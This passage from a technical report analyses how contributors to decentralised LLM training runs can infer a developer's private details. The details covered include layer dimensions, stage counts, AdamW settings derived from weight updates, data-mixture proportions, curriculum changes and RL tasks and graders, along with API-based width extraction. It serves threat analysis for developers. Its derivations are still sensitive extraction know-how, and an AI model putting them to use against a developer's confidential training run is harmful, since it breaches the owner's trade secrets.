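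Because the input table is separate, its gradient rows also show more clearly which tokens were in a batch than a tied table's would.

A contributor to a private run might not know the exact total, but developers often announce a model's approximate size. Here, "72B" would be enough to tell the two cases apart. The contributor also needs the vocabulary size, which it can get from the tokeniser. If the run uses subspace compression as published, the contributor can also get it from the table of token vectors that every node stores.

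#### Counting the stages

The settings may reveal how many stages there are. Training programs usually clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit. A pipeline node can't measure the length of the whole model's gradient, so Node-0 used a separate limit for each stage. Snewin gives it as 1/√S, where S is the number of stages, with a limit five times as high for the last stage. A middle worker that finds a limit of 0.25 can calculate

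S = 1 / 0.25² = 16

In Node-0, machines at all stages originally found each other through a shared directory, which would have let a worker count the stages directly. Pluralis later gave each stage its own directory because the shared one had become a bottleneck.

Contributors can estimate a model's total layers by multiplying the number in their own stage by the number of stages, but this assumes that every stage has the same number of layers. Orion-100B had 90 layers in 16 stages, and Cruz explains that the first and last stages held fewer because they also held the token tables. If the 14 middle stages held six layers each, a contributor with one of them would estimate 6 × 16 = 96 layers, about 7 per cent too many.

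#### Layers that differ elsewhere

A contributor who sees five identical layers can't conclude that the other 75 are the same. Some models use ordinary feed-forward blocks in some layers and a mixture of experts in the rest, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Others alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend to a short window. A contributor running a middle stage also can't tell how the output layer works or whether the loss has an extra term.

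A contributor can check the dimensions of other stages by leaving and rejoining the run until it has seen them. This is much easier than collecting the weights, because the dimensions stay the same throughout the run, so one look at each stage is enough. The rotating transforms in *Unextractable Protocol Models* don't prevent this, since they change the numbers in a matrix but not its shape.

### What a node needs to update its own weights

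If a node runs the optimiser itself, the coordinator has to send it every setting the optimiser uses. Lidin and colleagues list the following for Covenant-72B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Warm-up | Linear, over the first 1,500 steps |
| Decay | Along a cosine curve, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AdamW averaging rates, β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Weight decay, λ | 0.1 |
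| Local steps per round | 30 |
| Outer learning rate, applied to the averaged updates | 1, later 0.65 |

The node also needs the batch size, the sequence length, any clipping limit and the method for compressing its updates. It may receive the schedule all at once or one value at a time. Even if the values come one at a time, a contributor that stays for the whole run can record them and reconstruct the full schedule.

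A new worker also receives the optimiser's state, which summarises past gradients. Snewin puts the download for a worker joining Node-0 at 2.4 gigabytes per layer, and the gradient of a single layer at about 800 megabytes. AdamW would produce this threefold difference, because the download would contain one copy of the weights and two running averages, each the size of the gradient.

Contributors learn nothing directly about stages of training that the developer runs elsewhere. After the distributed run, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B offline on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and other tasks. They published the fine-tuning settings too, but a private developer could have kept them secret.

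### When the coordinator keeps the optimiser

A coordinator could instead collect gradients from the nodes, update the weights on its own machines and send back only the new weights. A contributor would then know each weight before and after the update and the gradient it computed itself, and could try to work out the optimiser settings from these.

For each weight w with gradient g, AdamW calculates

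m = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w = w − η·(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w)

Here m and v are AdamW's two running averages, which both start at zero. AdamW corrects for this at step t by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The weight decay term, λ·w, pulls weights towards zero.

#### The first step

At the first step, m = (1 − β₁)·g, and the correction divides this by 1 − β₁, so m̂ = g. In the same way, v̂ = g². Unless the gradient is close to zero, m̂/√v̂ is therefore either 1 or −1, and

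change in w ≈ −η·(±1 + λ·w)

Every weight moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. With a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.02, the decay term is 0.002, so the move differs from η by only 0.2 per cent. The contributor can therefore find the learning rate by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Plain gradient descent would move each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the same comparison shows which of the two optimisers the coordinator uses.

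A contributor can work out the weight decay, λ, from small differences in how far weights move. For example, two weights with positive gradients, one at 0.02 and one at −0.02, move by 1.002η and 0.998η, a difference of 0.004η. Dividing this by the 0.04 gap between the weights gives 0.1η, so λ is 0.1. Rounding would make an estimate from one pair unreliable, but a stage contains billions of weights to average over.

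#### Later steps

The second step depends on both gradients, which makes it possible to find β₁ and β₂. Three simple cases, ignoring ε and weight decay, show how:

| First gradient | Second gradient | Size of the second move | With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | η | 1.00η |
| g | −g | η·(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) | 0.053η |
| g | 0 | η·β₁/(1 + β₁)·√((1 + β₂)/β₂) | 0.68η |

Contributors can calculate the current learning rate from weights with two equal gradients. With that known, they can calculate β₁ from weights whose gradient reversed and β₂ from weights whose gradient fell to zero. Few weights match these cases exactly, but every weight provides an equation with the same few unknowns, and a standard curve-fitting program can solve the equations together. Contributors can also calculate ε from weights with very small gradients, because at the first step a weight whose gradient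 equals ε moves half as far as the others.

A contributor that joins late doesn't know the running averages m and v, but the influence of their starting values fades. After 100 steps, the starting value of v has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and that of m has almost none. A record of a few hundred steps should therefore be enough to fit the settings. Clipping adds one unknown scaling factor per step, so these unknowns are still far fewer than the model's weights.

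#### What spoils the fit

This is a derivation from the update rule, and it was not tested on a real run in any of the attacks described above. It also assumes the contributor knows the gradient the coordinator used. If several nodes hold the same stage, the coordinator averages their gradients, and each contributor knows only their own. The contributor can still work out the learning rate and weight decay from the first step, because that step depends only on the sign of the average gradient, which they can see from the direction in which the weights move. Finding β₁ and β₂ becomes much less reliable unless the contributor also receives the average.

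Rounding can hide even the first optimiser step. If Covenant-72B's warm-up starts at 1/1,500 of the peak learning rate, the first step changes a weight by 8 × 10⁻⁸. This change is visible at 32-bit precision, where neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. In the 16-bit format BF16, the gap between values is 0.00012, so nearly all the weights would appear unchanged.

Compressing the returned changes also worsens the fit. When each change can take only four values, the differences that identify λ, β₁ and β₂ mostly disappear. If the coordinator sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later, each message mixes the effects of several steps. Returning weights only after many steps causes a similar problem, because the contributor sees only the total movement. The contributor can still roughly estimate the learning rate from the largest changes, because a weight that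 moves the same way for 30 steps travels about 30η.

Sending gradients and weights at full precision would be very slow. The five-layer stage above has 4.3 billion weights, so its gradient takes up 8.6 gigabytes even at 16 bits. At the speeds Lidin and colleagues assumed, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, sending the gradient would take over ten minutes per step and receiving the weights over two. A coordinator that runs the optimiser itself and connects to contributors over home internet would therefore have to compress the data heavily or exchange it rarely, and either would protect the optimiser settings as a side effect.

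### Watching the developer change course

Contributors can also see settings change during the run. Around step 80,000, Covenant-72B had fewer peers than planned and needed a longer schedule to reach its target number of tokens, so Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or about six and a half days at 21 minutes per round) before letting it fall again.

At about 110,000 steps, the loss and several other measures stopped improving. Lidin and colleagues cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 and report that this helped. Every peer applied the outer step to its own copy of the model, so every peer's software must have received the new value. Peers also had the weights and training text, so they could measure the loss before and after the change.

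The outer learning rate would have been almost impossible to hide in this system. Each new weight equals the old weight minus the outer rate times the average update, and every peer could download the updates that went into the average. If the average update for a weight is 0.002 and the weight moves by 0.0013, the rate is 0.0013/0.002 = 0.65.

Contributors see the developer's changes to the settings, so they can learn that the first choice had stopped working and when the developer noticed, which a list of final settings wouldn't show. But they don't see the experiments behind the changes. Cruz's team ran more than 750 experiments with smaller models before Orion-100B, and Snewin's team tested its clipping limits in several centralised runs. A contributor can copy the resulting values but doesn't learn which alternatives failed or how much each setting matters.

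### Closed binaries and obfuscated code

A developer can send contributors a compiled program without its source. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier researchers have used disassemblers such as Ghidra and IDA Pro to recover parts of models from compiled files. This takes skill in reverse engineering, so withholding the source probably deters people who are only casually curious. But contributors can still profile the program. Once Anwar and colleagues had trained their classifier, they could profile an executable and identify the model's architecture in under a minute.

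Obfuscation makes a program harder to analyse by scrambling its structure and adding misleading instructions. There is little evidence on how long this works, and none of the attacks above was tested on an obfuscated training client. Jain and colleagues, who scramble only the memory layout, describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accept that an attacker who controls the host can undo the scrambling.

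The GPU's operations are harder to disguise than the code. Anwar and colleagues suggest adding dummy computations or running operations in random order, but warn that some changes could slow the program considerably. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest randomly switching between smaller variants of a model. That might work for answering queries, but nodes that train together need to work on the same model.

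Contributors also have a long time to work out the architecture, which normally stays the same for the whole run (42 days for INTELLECT-1). They can keep trying after the run ends, since anyone can keep a copy of the program. The obfuscation therefore has to withstand every participant, both during the run and afterwards. A developer can replace the client with a newly obfuscated version every week, but someone who has already worked out the model's dimensions doesn't need to start again.

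Contributors have their own reasons to refuse code they can't read, because it runs on their machine, uses their network connection and may have access to their files. Jain and colleagues mention the XZ Utils backdoor as a case where one compromised package could open otherwise isolated machines to an attacker. Contributors who can't inspect a client have to trust that its developer hasn't added or overlooked a similar backdoor.

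Readable code also helps contributors improve performance. Covenant AI's network rewarded peers that beat the default software, which would be difficult with a sealed client. Prime Intellect open-sourced its training framework and invited others to help develop it. A developer that insists on secrecy may therefore get fewer contributors or have to pay them more, although nobody seems to have directly measured how many would refuse.

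### What outsiders learn through an API

Most people use closed models through an API, which accepts text and returns the model's output. They can't see the code, the shapes or the hardware, but the output can reveal part of the design. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 study in which Carlini, Paleka and others extracted an embedding layer from OpenAI models using only API access.

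Output scores leak the model's width for the same reason that gradients leak small batches. A model computes its vocabulary scores by multiplying its final activation vector by the output table. With Covenant-72B's dimensions, each answer has 262,144 scores, all computed from only 8,192 numbers, so the score vectors lie in a subspace with 8,192 dimensions. Someone can find the width by collecting score vectors for many different prompts and counting how many are linearly independent. After the first 8,192 independent vectors, each new one is a linear combination of those already collected.

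This method needs the full set of scores, or enough control over the API to reconstruct them, and a provider can choose to return only the chosen text. It reveals the width, and the output table but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. It doesn't reveal the number of layers, the attention heads, the feed-forward width or the optimiser settings. A contributor who runs one middle stage can read the width, heads and feed-forward size directly, and a node that updates its own weights also has the optimiser settings.

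## Estimating the data mixture, curriculum and reinforcement learning tasks

A contributor needs far less text to estimate the data mixture than to copy the training set, because the proportions in a random sample are close to those in the whole. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that a poor mixture wastes compute and makes the model less capable, so developers put a lot of work into these proportions.

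A Covenant-72B peer trained on about a hundred-thousandth of the training set in one round. That is enough to estimate the main proportions of the data mixture to within about one percentage point.

### Estimating the mixture from one round

Suppose a source makes up a share p of the training data, and a contributor receives n sequences drawn independently at random. The contributor counts the sequences from that source and divides by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this estimate and the true share, is

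√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 per cent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. A Covenant-72B peer trained on 5,760 sequences per round, so for a source with a 27 per cent share

√(0.27 × 0.73/5,760) = 0.00585

1.96 × 0.00585 = 0.01147

The estimate would therefore be within about 1.1 percentage points. Instruction data, which consists of requests with model answers, had this share in Covenant-72B's annealing phase. Lidin and colleagues give the whole blend, and the same formula gives the margins:

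| Source | Share | Margin after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 27% | ±1.1 points |
| Natural web text, replayed so that the model doesn't forget it | 25% | ±1.1 points |
| Synthetic web text, written by other models | 20% | ±1.0 points |
| Code | 15% | ±0.9 points |
| Mathematics | 13% | ±0.9 points |

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula, so training on ten times as much data would not make the mixture harder to estimate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sequences. After a full day and about 390,000 sequences, the margin for a 27 per cent source is 0.14 percentage points. A contributor who labelled 100 sequences by hand would have a margin of about nine points.

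Estimating a small source's share takes a larger sample. A source with a 0.1 per cent share supplies about six sequences per round, which is enough to notice the source but not to estimate its share well. At 0.01 per cent, a peer would see no sequences from the source in more than half of all rounds.

A contributor can skip the counting if its own node mixes the sources, because the node's settings must then include the proportions.

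### Clustered samples and labelling errors

The formula treats each sequence as a separate random draw, which is wrong if long documents stay together. If every document fills ten sequences and all ten go to the same node, they amount to one draw. The 5,760 sequences then count as 576, and the margin for a 27 per cent source grows to 3.6 points. In general,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of sequences in each group. The correlation ρ is 1 if all the sequences in a group come from the same source, and 0 if the grouping makes no difference.

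Shards that each hold a single source distort the sample much more. A peer would take about three hours to train on a shard of 100 million tokens, and if that shard held only code, the peer would see nothing else in that time. Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would fill 11,000 such shards. A contributor would need several thousand of these shards to estimate the mixture as precisely as they could from one well-shuffled round.

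The contributor also has to work out which source each sequence came from, and a classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 13 per cent of the data is mathematics. The classifier recognises 90 per cent of it, but also labels 3 per cent of everything else as mathematics. The measured share is

0.13 × 0.90 + 0.87 × 0.03 = 0.143

This is 1.3 points too high, and collecting more text won't bring it down. But a contributor can measure the two error rates on text of known origin and correct for them:

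(0.143 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.13

The correction works badly when two sources look alike. The classifier then assigns a given label to both at nearly the same rate, and dividing by the small difference between the two rates magnifies any other error. In Covenant-72B's annealing blend, synthetic and natural web text would probably be the hardest pair to separate.

### Noticing a change of curriculum

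By comparing samples from different dates, a contributor can work out the curriculum. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public collection, before switching to 14.2 billion tokens of the annealing blend. With the average number of peers and the default batch size, the annealing phase would have lasted

14.2 billion / (16.9 × 11.8 million) ≈ 71 rounds

or about 25 hours.

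A peer could have noticed the switch to the annealing blend within one training step, or about 40 seconds. Instruction data, code and mathematics make up 55 per cent of that blend. If a classifier mistook 5 per cent of ordinary web text for one of these categories, the number of sequences it flagged in a step of 192 would jump from about 10 to more than 100. Before the switch, chance would rarely take that number above 20. Peers also downloaded shards ahead of time, so they could have spotted the new data before training on it. The learning rate was another clue, because it rose again at the start of the phase and then fell quickly.

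Smaller changes take longer to detect. To compare a share p₁ before a change with a share p₂ after it, using n sequences from each period, the contributor needs the standard error of the difference:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If the share of code rises from 10 to 12 per cent, one round from each period gives a standard error of 0.6 points, so the change is easy to detect. Detecting a rise of half a point would take about 12 rounds from each period, or roughly four hours before the change and four hours after.

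But the contributor has to be taking part at the right time. The annealing phase, which used the most carefully chosen data, accounted for only 1.3 per cent of Covenant-72B's pretraining tokens, so someone who left a few days before the end would have missed it.

### Filters, duplicates and synthetic text

Developers often score web pages for quality with a classifier and discard those below a cut-off. A contributor who scored its sample with the same classifier would see the scores stop abruptly at the cut-off. For example, if the remaining scores were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the lowest of 5,760 scores would on average be 0.00007 above the cut-off.

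If the developer's classifier is private, the contributor can train a substitute to distinguish pages in its shards, which the developer kept, from unfiltered pages in a public web crawl. The substitute roughly reproduces the filter's effect, so the contributor can use it to select new pages, but it doesn't show how the developer built the filter.

Duplicates are harder to measure from a small sample. Covenant-72B's training set has about 537 million sequences. If every sequence appeared twice, at random places, a peer's sample from a single round would contain a matching pair only about one time in 32. But the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the sample size, because each new sequence can match any earlier one. A day's sample would in that case contain about 140 pairs, so finding none would suggest that the developer had removed duplicates.

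The same count can reveal which sources the developer repeats. Suppose a source has a share w of the training data and each of its sequences appears r times. A sample of n sequences from a training set of N contains about

w(r − 1)n² / 2N

matching pairs from that source. With a share of 5 per cent and four repetitions, this gives about 21 pairs in a day. If the developer finishes one pass over the source before starting the next, the copies may be weeks apart, and the contributor would need records from both periods.

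Instruction data include the prompts. During the annealing phase, a peer would have received about 1,550 sequences of instruction data per round. Synthetic web text usually comes without the prompt that produced it, but recurring openings, headings and phrases can hint at the prompt. A contributor could guess a prompt, run it through a public model and compare the results with the sample.

Contributors can also learn from the order of documents. If neighbouring documents in a packed sequence are often on the same subject, the developer probably grouped related text on purpose.

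### Inferring a mixture from the tokeniser

People who never see the training text can also estimate a mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this as the inverse of the usual problem, in which a developer looks for the best mixture to train on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses only the tokeniser.

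Most tokenisers come from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in its training text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The finished tokeniser includes the list of merges in order, and the order depends on the training text. GPT-4o's tokeniser merged a semicolon with a line break at step 52, which suggests that its training text contained a lot of code.

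Suppose a tokeniser's training text contained only English and code, and these pairs occurred at the following rates per thousand (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 60 |
| t and h | 30 | 5 |
| a and n | 20 | 4 |
| Opening and closing bracket | 1 | 30 |

Let c be the share of code. If the tokeniser merged the two spaces before "th", the spaces must have been at least as common:

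60c + 2(1 − c) ≥ 5c + 30(1 − c), so c ≥ 0.34

If it merged "an" before the brackets,

4c + 20(1 − c) ≥ 30c + 1(1 − c), so c ≤ 0.42

These two merges put the share of code between 34 and 42 per cent. A real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives many such inequalities. Hayase and colleagues only have samples of each kind of text, so the inequalities can conflict slightly. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

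In tests with 100 tokenisers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the method's estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For five English sources, such as books and web pages, they were off by about 1.3 points, while random guesses were off by about 20. Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenisers. They estimated that code made up 63 per cent of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokeniser, and that text in languages other than English made up 39 per cent for GPT-4o's.

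These figures describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A borrowed tokeniser reveals nothing about the borrower's own data mixture. Covenant-72B, for example, uses Gemma 3's tokeniser. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokeniser come from GPT-3.5's, so Hayase and colleagues could study only the last 27,744.

### Inferring a mixture from the model

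*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture from text the model writes. It gives the model neutral prompts, sorts the output into categories with a classifier, and corrects for the classifier's mistakes. The correction extends the one described above to a table of error rates for every pair of categories.

They score an estimate by how far it overlaps with the true mixture, with 100 per cent for a perfect match. The scores look high for models trained on six broad categories of text, but most of that text came from the web. Someone who answered "100 per cent web" without looking at the model would score exactly the true web share:

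| Model | LLMSurgeon's score | Score for answering "100% web" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 76.9% |

The blind guess is more accurate than the method for OLMo-2. The method is also inaccurate for small sources. Books made up 12.6 per cent of OLMo-3's data, but the estimate was 3.4 per cent. A contributor with 5,760 independent sequences and accurate labels would have an error of at most 0.9 percentage points.

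Data mixtures are even harder to estimate when the categories are finer. Scores were 62 to 66 per cent for models trained on 17 kinds of text, and 30 per cent for a model trained on 87 programming languages. When Luo and colleagues tried to separate two overlapping web collections, C4 and Common Crawl, the score for a 7-billion-weight Llama model fell from 95 to 42 per cent.

A peer that holds the whole model could use this method at several points in a run to look for curriculum changes. Luo and colleagues tried it on saved versions of the Amber model. The estimates for web text and code swung widely in the middle of training. They think this probably reflects a staged curriculum. But a peer that receives the training text can see such changes directly. The survey also describes Data Proportion Detection, which combines the model's output with formulas that predict how the mixture affects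 the loss on each source.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to estimate the mixture of data it was fine-tuned on. They blend the two sets of weights to create intermediate models. In these models, they measure how closely the gradients for each kind of text point in the direction the weights moved during fine-tuning. A small neural network converts these measurements into proportions.

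The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only 5,000 examples and treated the classes within a dataset, such as news topics, as the sources. Using real intermediate versions of the model instead of blended ones made the estimates worse on average, so a contributor using this method would gain little from having saved every version. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) also predicts mixtures from weights, but its models have at most 150,000 weights and were trained only on mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia.

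### What reinforcement learning workers receive

In reinforcement learning, the valuable data are the tasks and the scoring methods. An environment is the software that presents a task, responds to the model's actions and scores the result. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* reports that Prime Intellect considers environments a critical bottleneck for AI progress.

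Generating attempts at a task takes more compute than training on them, so it's the work developers most want to distribute. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used about 4.5 times as much compute to generate attempts as to train on them. They started with QwQ-32B, a public model with 32 billion weights, and let anyone join as a worker for this step, but ran the training on a cluster they trusted.

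An INTELLECT-2 worker first downloaded the complete weights, a 62-gigabyte file that took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the workers. It then picked its tasks using a seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

This stopped workers from choosing easy tasks, because a validator could repeat the calculation. But a worker that picks tasks this way needs access to the list it picks from, which in this run had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. The list was public, but workers would have had the same access to a private one.

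The worker wrote its answers and reported the rewards. It ran the model's code on its own machine against unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right results, so it had the tests as well as the tasks. It also needed the correct answers to grade mathematics.

The reward formula was

total reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

The task reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit for passing some of a program's tests, because a model could earn it by memorising the public ones. The prompt stated a target length in tokens, and the reward fell by α = 0.0003 for each token by which the answer missed that target. A correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over would receive 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Hiding α in a compiled program would not keep it secret, because a worker could calculate it from the rewards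 for two correct answers that missed their targets by different amounts.

#### Difficulty filters

Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each task eight times, and kept the tasks it solved between one and four times. In an earlier experiment, rewards had barely improved until they removed the tasks that were too easy or too hard.

Workers received the tasks that passed the filter, though they didn't need the filter itself. A contributor could run each task eight times on several public models and see which model most often solved a task one to four times. The match wouldn't be perfect, because the attempts are random. A model that solves a problem one time in eight on average will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

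A second filter, applied during the run, removed problems whose answers all earned the same reward. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so these problems provide almost no training signal. The system kept requesting answers until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results. A contributor who grades their own answers can tell which problems would pass this filter. If 4 out of 16 answers are correct, they can also estimate that the current model solves the problem about a quarter of the time.

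### A 2026 successor

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps training on a central machine and has distant workers generate the text, mainly to cut costs. The workers used consumer GPUs that rented for $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for a data-centre A100. Training an 8-billion-weight model to the same accuracy on a mathematics test cost 33 to 36 per cent less than with centralised training.

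ECHO-2's workers store complete copies of the model and calculate the rewards themselves. They also pass new weights from one worker to the next in chains. This reduces the load on the coordinator's connection, but the weights travel directly between contributors' machines. INTELLECT-2 had used relay servers instead, partly so that workers wouldn't learn each other's network addresses.

Song and colleagues describe INTELLECT-2 as distributing the training as well as the writing, but Jaghouar and colleagues' own report places the training on the trusted cluster. The two systems therefore expose much the same information:

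| Item | INTELLECT-2 | ECHO-2 | Can the coordinator keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Workers | Workers | Not from a worker that writes whole answers |
| Model weights | Workers, in full | Workers, in full | Only by splitting the model |
| Grading code, tests and correct answers | Workers | Workers | Yes |
| Reward calculation | Workers | Workers | Yes |
| Choice of which answers to train on | Training side | Central learner | Yes |
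| Loss and optimiser settings | Trusted cluster | Central learner | Yes |

### Keeping the graders at the coordinator

Prime Intellect's next model shows how a coordinator can withhold more of this information from contributors. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called the orchestrator, which manages the environments, sends prompts to ordinary model servers and scores the text they return. The system also sorts problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solves them, and chooses how many to draw from each. The servers don't need the grading code or the pools to generate answers.

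Senghaas and colleagues ran this on up to 512 data-centre GPUs, but the same division would work with outside workers. The coordinator would have to run the model-written code itself, in isolated environments, and send the worker every message the model needs to read. In a task with many steps, the worker would therefore see how the environment responds, even without having the environment's code.

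Workers could still collect the prompts. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open network in which workers download a new version of the model about every six minutes, write answers to assigned prompts and report the rewards. The busiest worker produced over 7,000 answers in one six-minute window. At 16 answers per prompt, this is about 440 prompts, or 6.25 per cent of the 7,000 training problems. If the system drew them afresh each time, the worker would see

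1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁵⁰ = 96 per cent

of the problems in 50 windows, which is five hours.

Using outside validators can give more people access to the grading code. In grail-v0, validators need it to recalculate the rewards and catch cheating. The central trainer makes the final selection from three to four times as many answers as it can use. It discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward and ranks the rest. The selection code is public, but a private developer could keep such code on the trainer.

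A worker without the grader might still be able to infer some rewards by checking how likely each new version of the model is to write the worker's earlier answers. Training makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. None of these projects tested this method. An INTELLECT-2 step used 4,096 answers, so the effect of any one answer may be too small to detect.

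### Generating answers with hidden weights

INTELLECT-2, ECHO-2 and grail-v0 all give each worker the complete model, so none of them would suit a developer who wants to keep the weights hidden.

Faster ways of sending updates don't change this. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99 per cent of weights stay the same after a reinforcement learning step when rounded to BF16. Their method sends only the changed values, which reduces an update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, the smaller update takes 11 seconds to send instead of 19 minutes. The worker applies the changes to its existing copy and ends up with exactly the same BF16 weights as the trainer.

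Splitting the model into stages for generating answers too would hide the weights, but it would be slow because each token has to pass through every stage before the model can start on the next token. With 16 stages that each take 50 milliseconds, including network delay, a token would take 0.8 seconds. An answer of 8,192 tokens, the longest allowed in ECHO-2's main tests, would take about 1.8 hours. The stages could work on many answers at once, so the hardware needn't sit idle.

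The bigger problem is that the model keeps changing while the answer is being written. An ECHO-2 training step took about 27 minutes, so this answer would be about four steps out of date. Song and colleagues found that training still worked well with answers up to six steps old, but a limit of 11 steps could make it unstable. Split writing therefore looks feasible for answers of this length, but an answer of 32,768 tokens would take over seven hours and be 16 steps out of date.

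If the coordinator ran the first and last stages itself, contributors running the other stages would receive the prompts only as activations. When the starting model is public, as QwQ-32B was, contributors could use the inversion attacks described earlier on these activations. Reinforcement learning changes the weights slowly, so a single inverter might keep working for much of the run.

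## What the disclosed information is worth to a competitor

A secret is worth something to a competitor only if it is better than what the competitor can already get for free. Compute is the usual measure of the gain from a better training method. A method that reaches the same quality with k times less compute saves a fraction 1 − 1/k of the compute cost, so a twofold improvement saves half and a 1.1-fold improvement saves 9 per cent.

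The gain can also be expressed as time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A k-fold improvement therefore equals

12 × ln k / ln 6 months

of average progress, or 4.6 months for a twofold one. This conversion is rough, because progress is uneven and the competitor may have been about to find the same method anyway.

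### The text itself

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the work behind the DCLM collection, tested how much the choice of training text matters. For each model size, it fixed the architecture, training code and compute, and varied only the dataset, drawing the text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of public web pages. The best filter was a simple classifier that favoured pages resembling instruction data or popular answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations.

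A model with 7 billion weights scored about 41 on a core set of tests when trained on the top 10 per cent of pages, as ranked by a classifier. The score was about 36 when the classifier favoured pages resembling Wikipedia instead, and about 39 with the original classifier and the top 20 per cent of pages. Two small decisions, what to compare pages with and where to put the cut-off, therefore changed the score by several points at the same compute.

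A contributor receives the result of both decisions. The DCLM team trained each of its classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text. A Covenant-72B peer received about 400,000 sequences in a day, which should be enough to train a substitute filter.

Later datasets improved on DCLM. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 5.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for models with 8 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. DatologyAI (2025), which sells data curation and so has an interest in high figures, reports in *BeyondWeb* that its synthetic text trained models up to 7.7 times as fast as open web text, and 2.7 times as fast as a public synthetic collection. Even if both figures are right, 2.7 is the better guide to what a leak would be worth, because a competitor can already download the public collection.

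Part of a dataset can be worth nearly as much as all of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. Someone with a random quarter of a private dataset could therefore train on it four times and get most of the benefit of the whole. One of 20 equal nodes can see 19 per cent of a dataset over four reshuffled passes, which is slightly less than a quarter. The paper's experiments mostly used web text, and repetition might work less well on a small annealing set.

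Buyers also pay for private text that was never meant for AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes Google's winning $10 million bid for the corporate data of Spirit Airlines, which had gone bankrupt. According to a court filing, the data consisted of about 1.9 billion internal emails, 664 million Microsoft Teams items and 30 million lines of code. The founder of a small cryptocurrency company that was closing down received roughly $25,000 for its code. In both cases the buyer still had to sort the material, whereas a contributor's shards hold text that a developer has already cleaned and selected.

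### The data mixture and curriculum

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the highest estimates of how much a good data mixture improves training. Xie and colleagues used a model with 280 million weights to choose the proportions for The Pile, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on that mixture. The larger model matched the accuracy of one trained on The Pile's default proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher.

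The default proportions may have been easy to beat. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of choosing a mixture and found that none consistently achieved better average test perplexity than giving every source an equal share. A leaked mixture would therefore help a competitor with a poor mixture much more than one that had already tuned its own.

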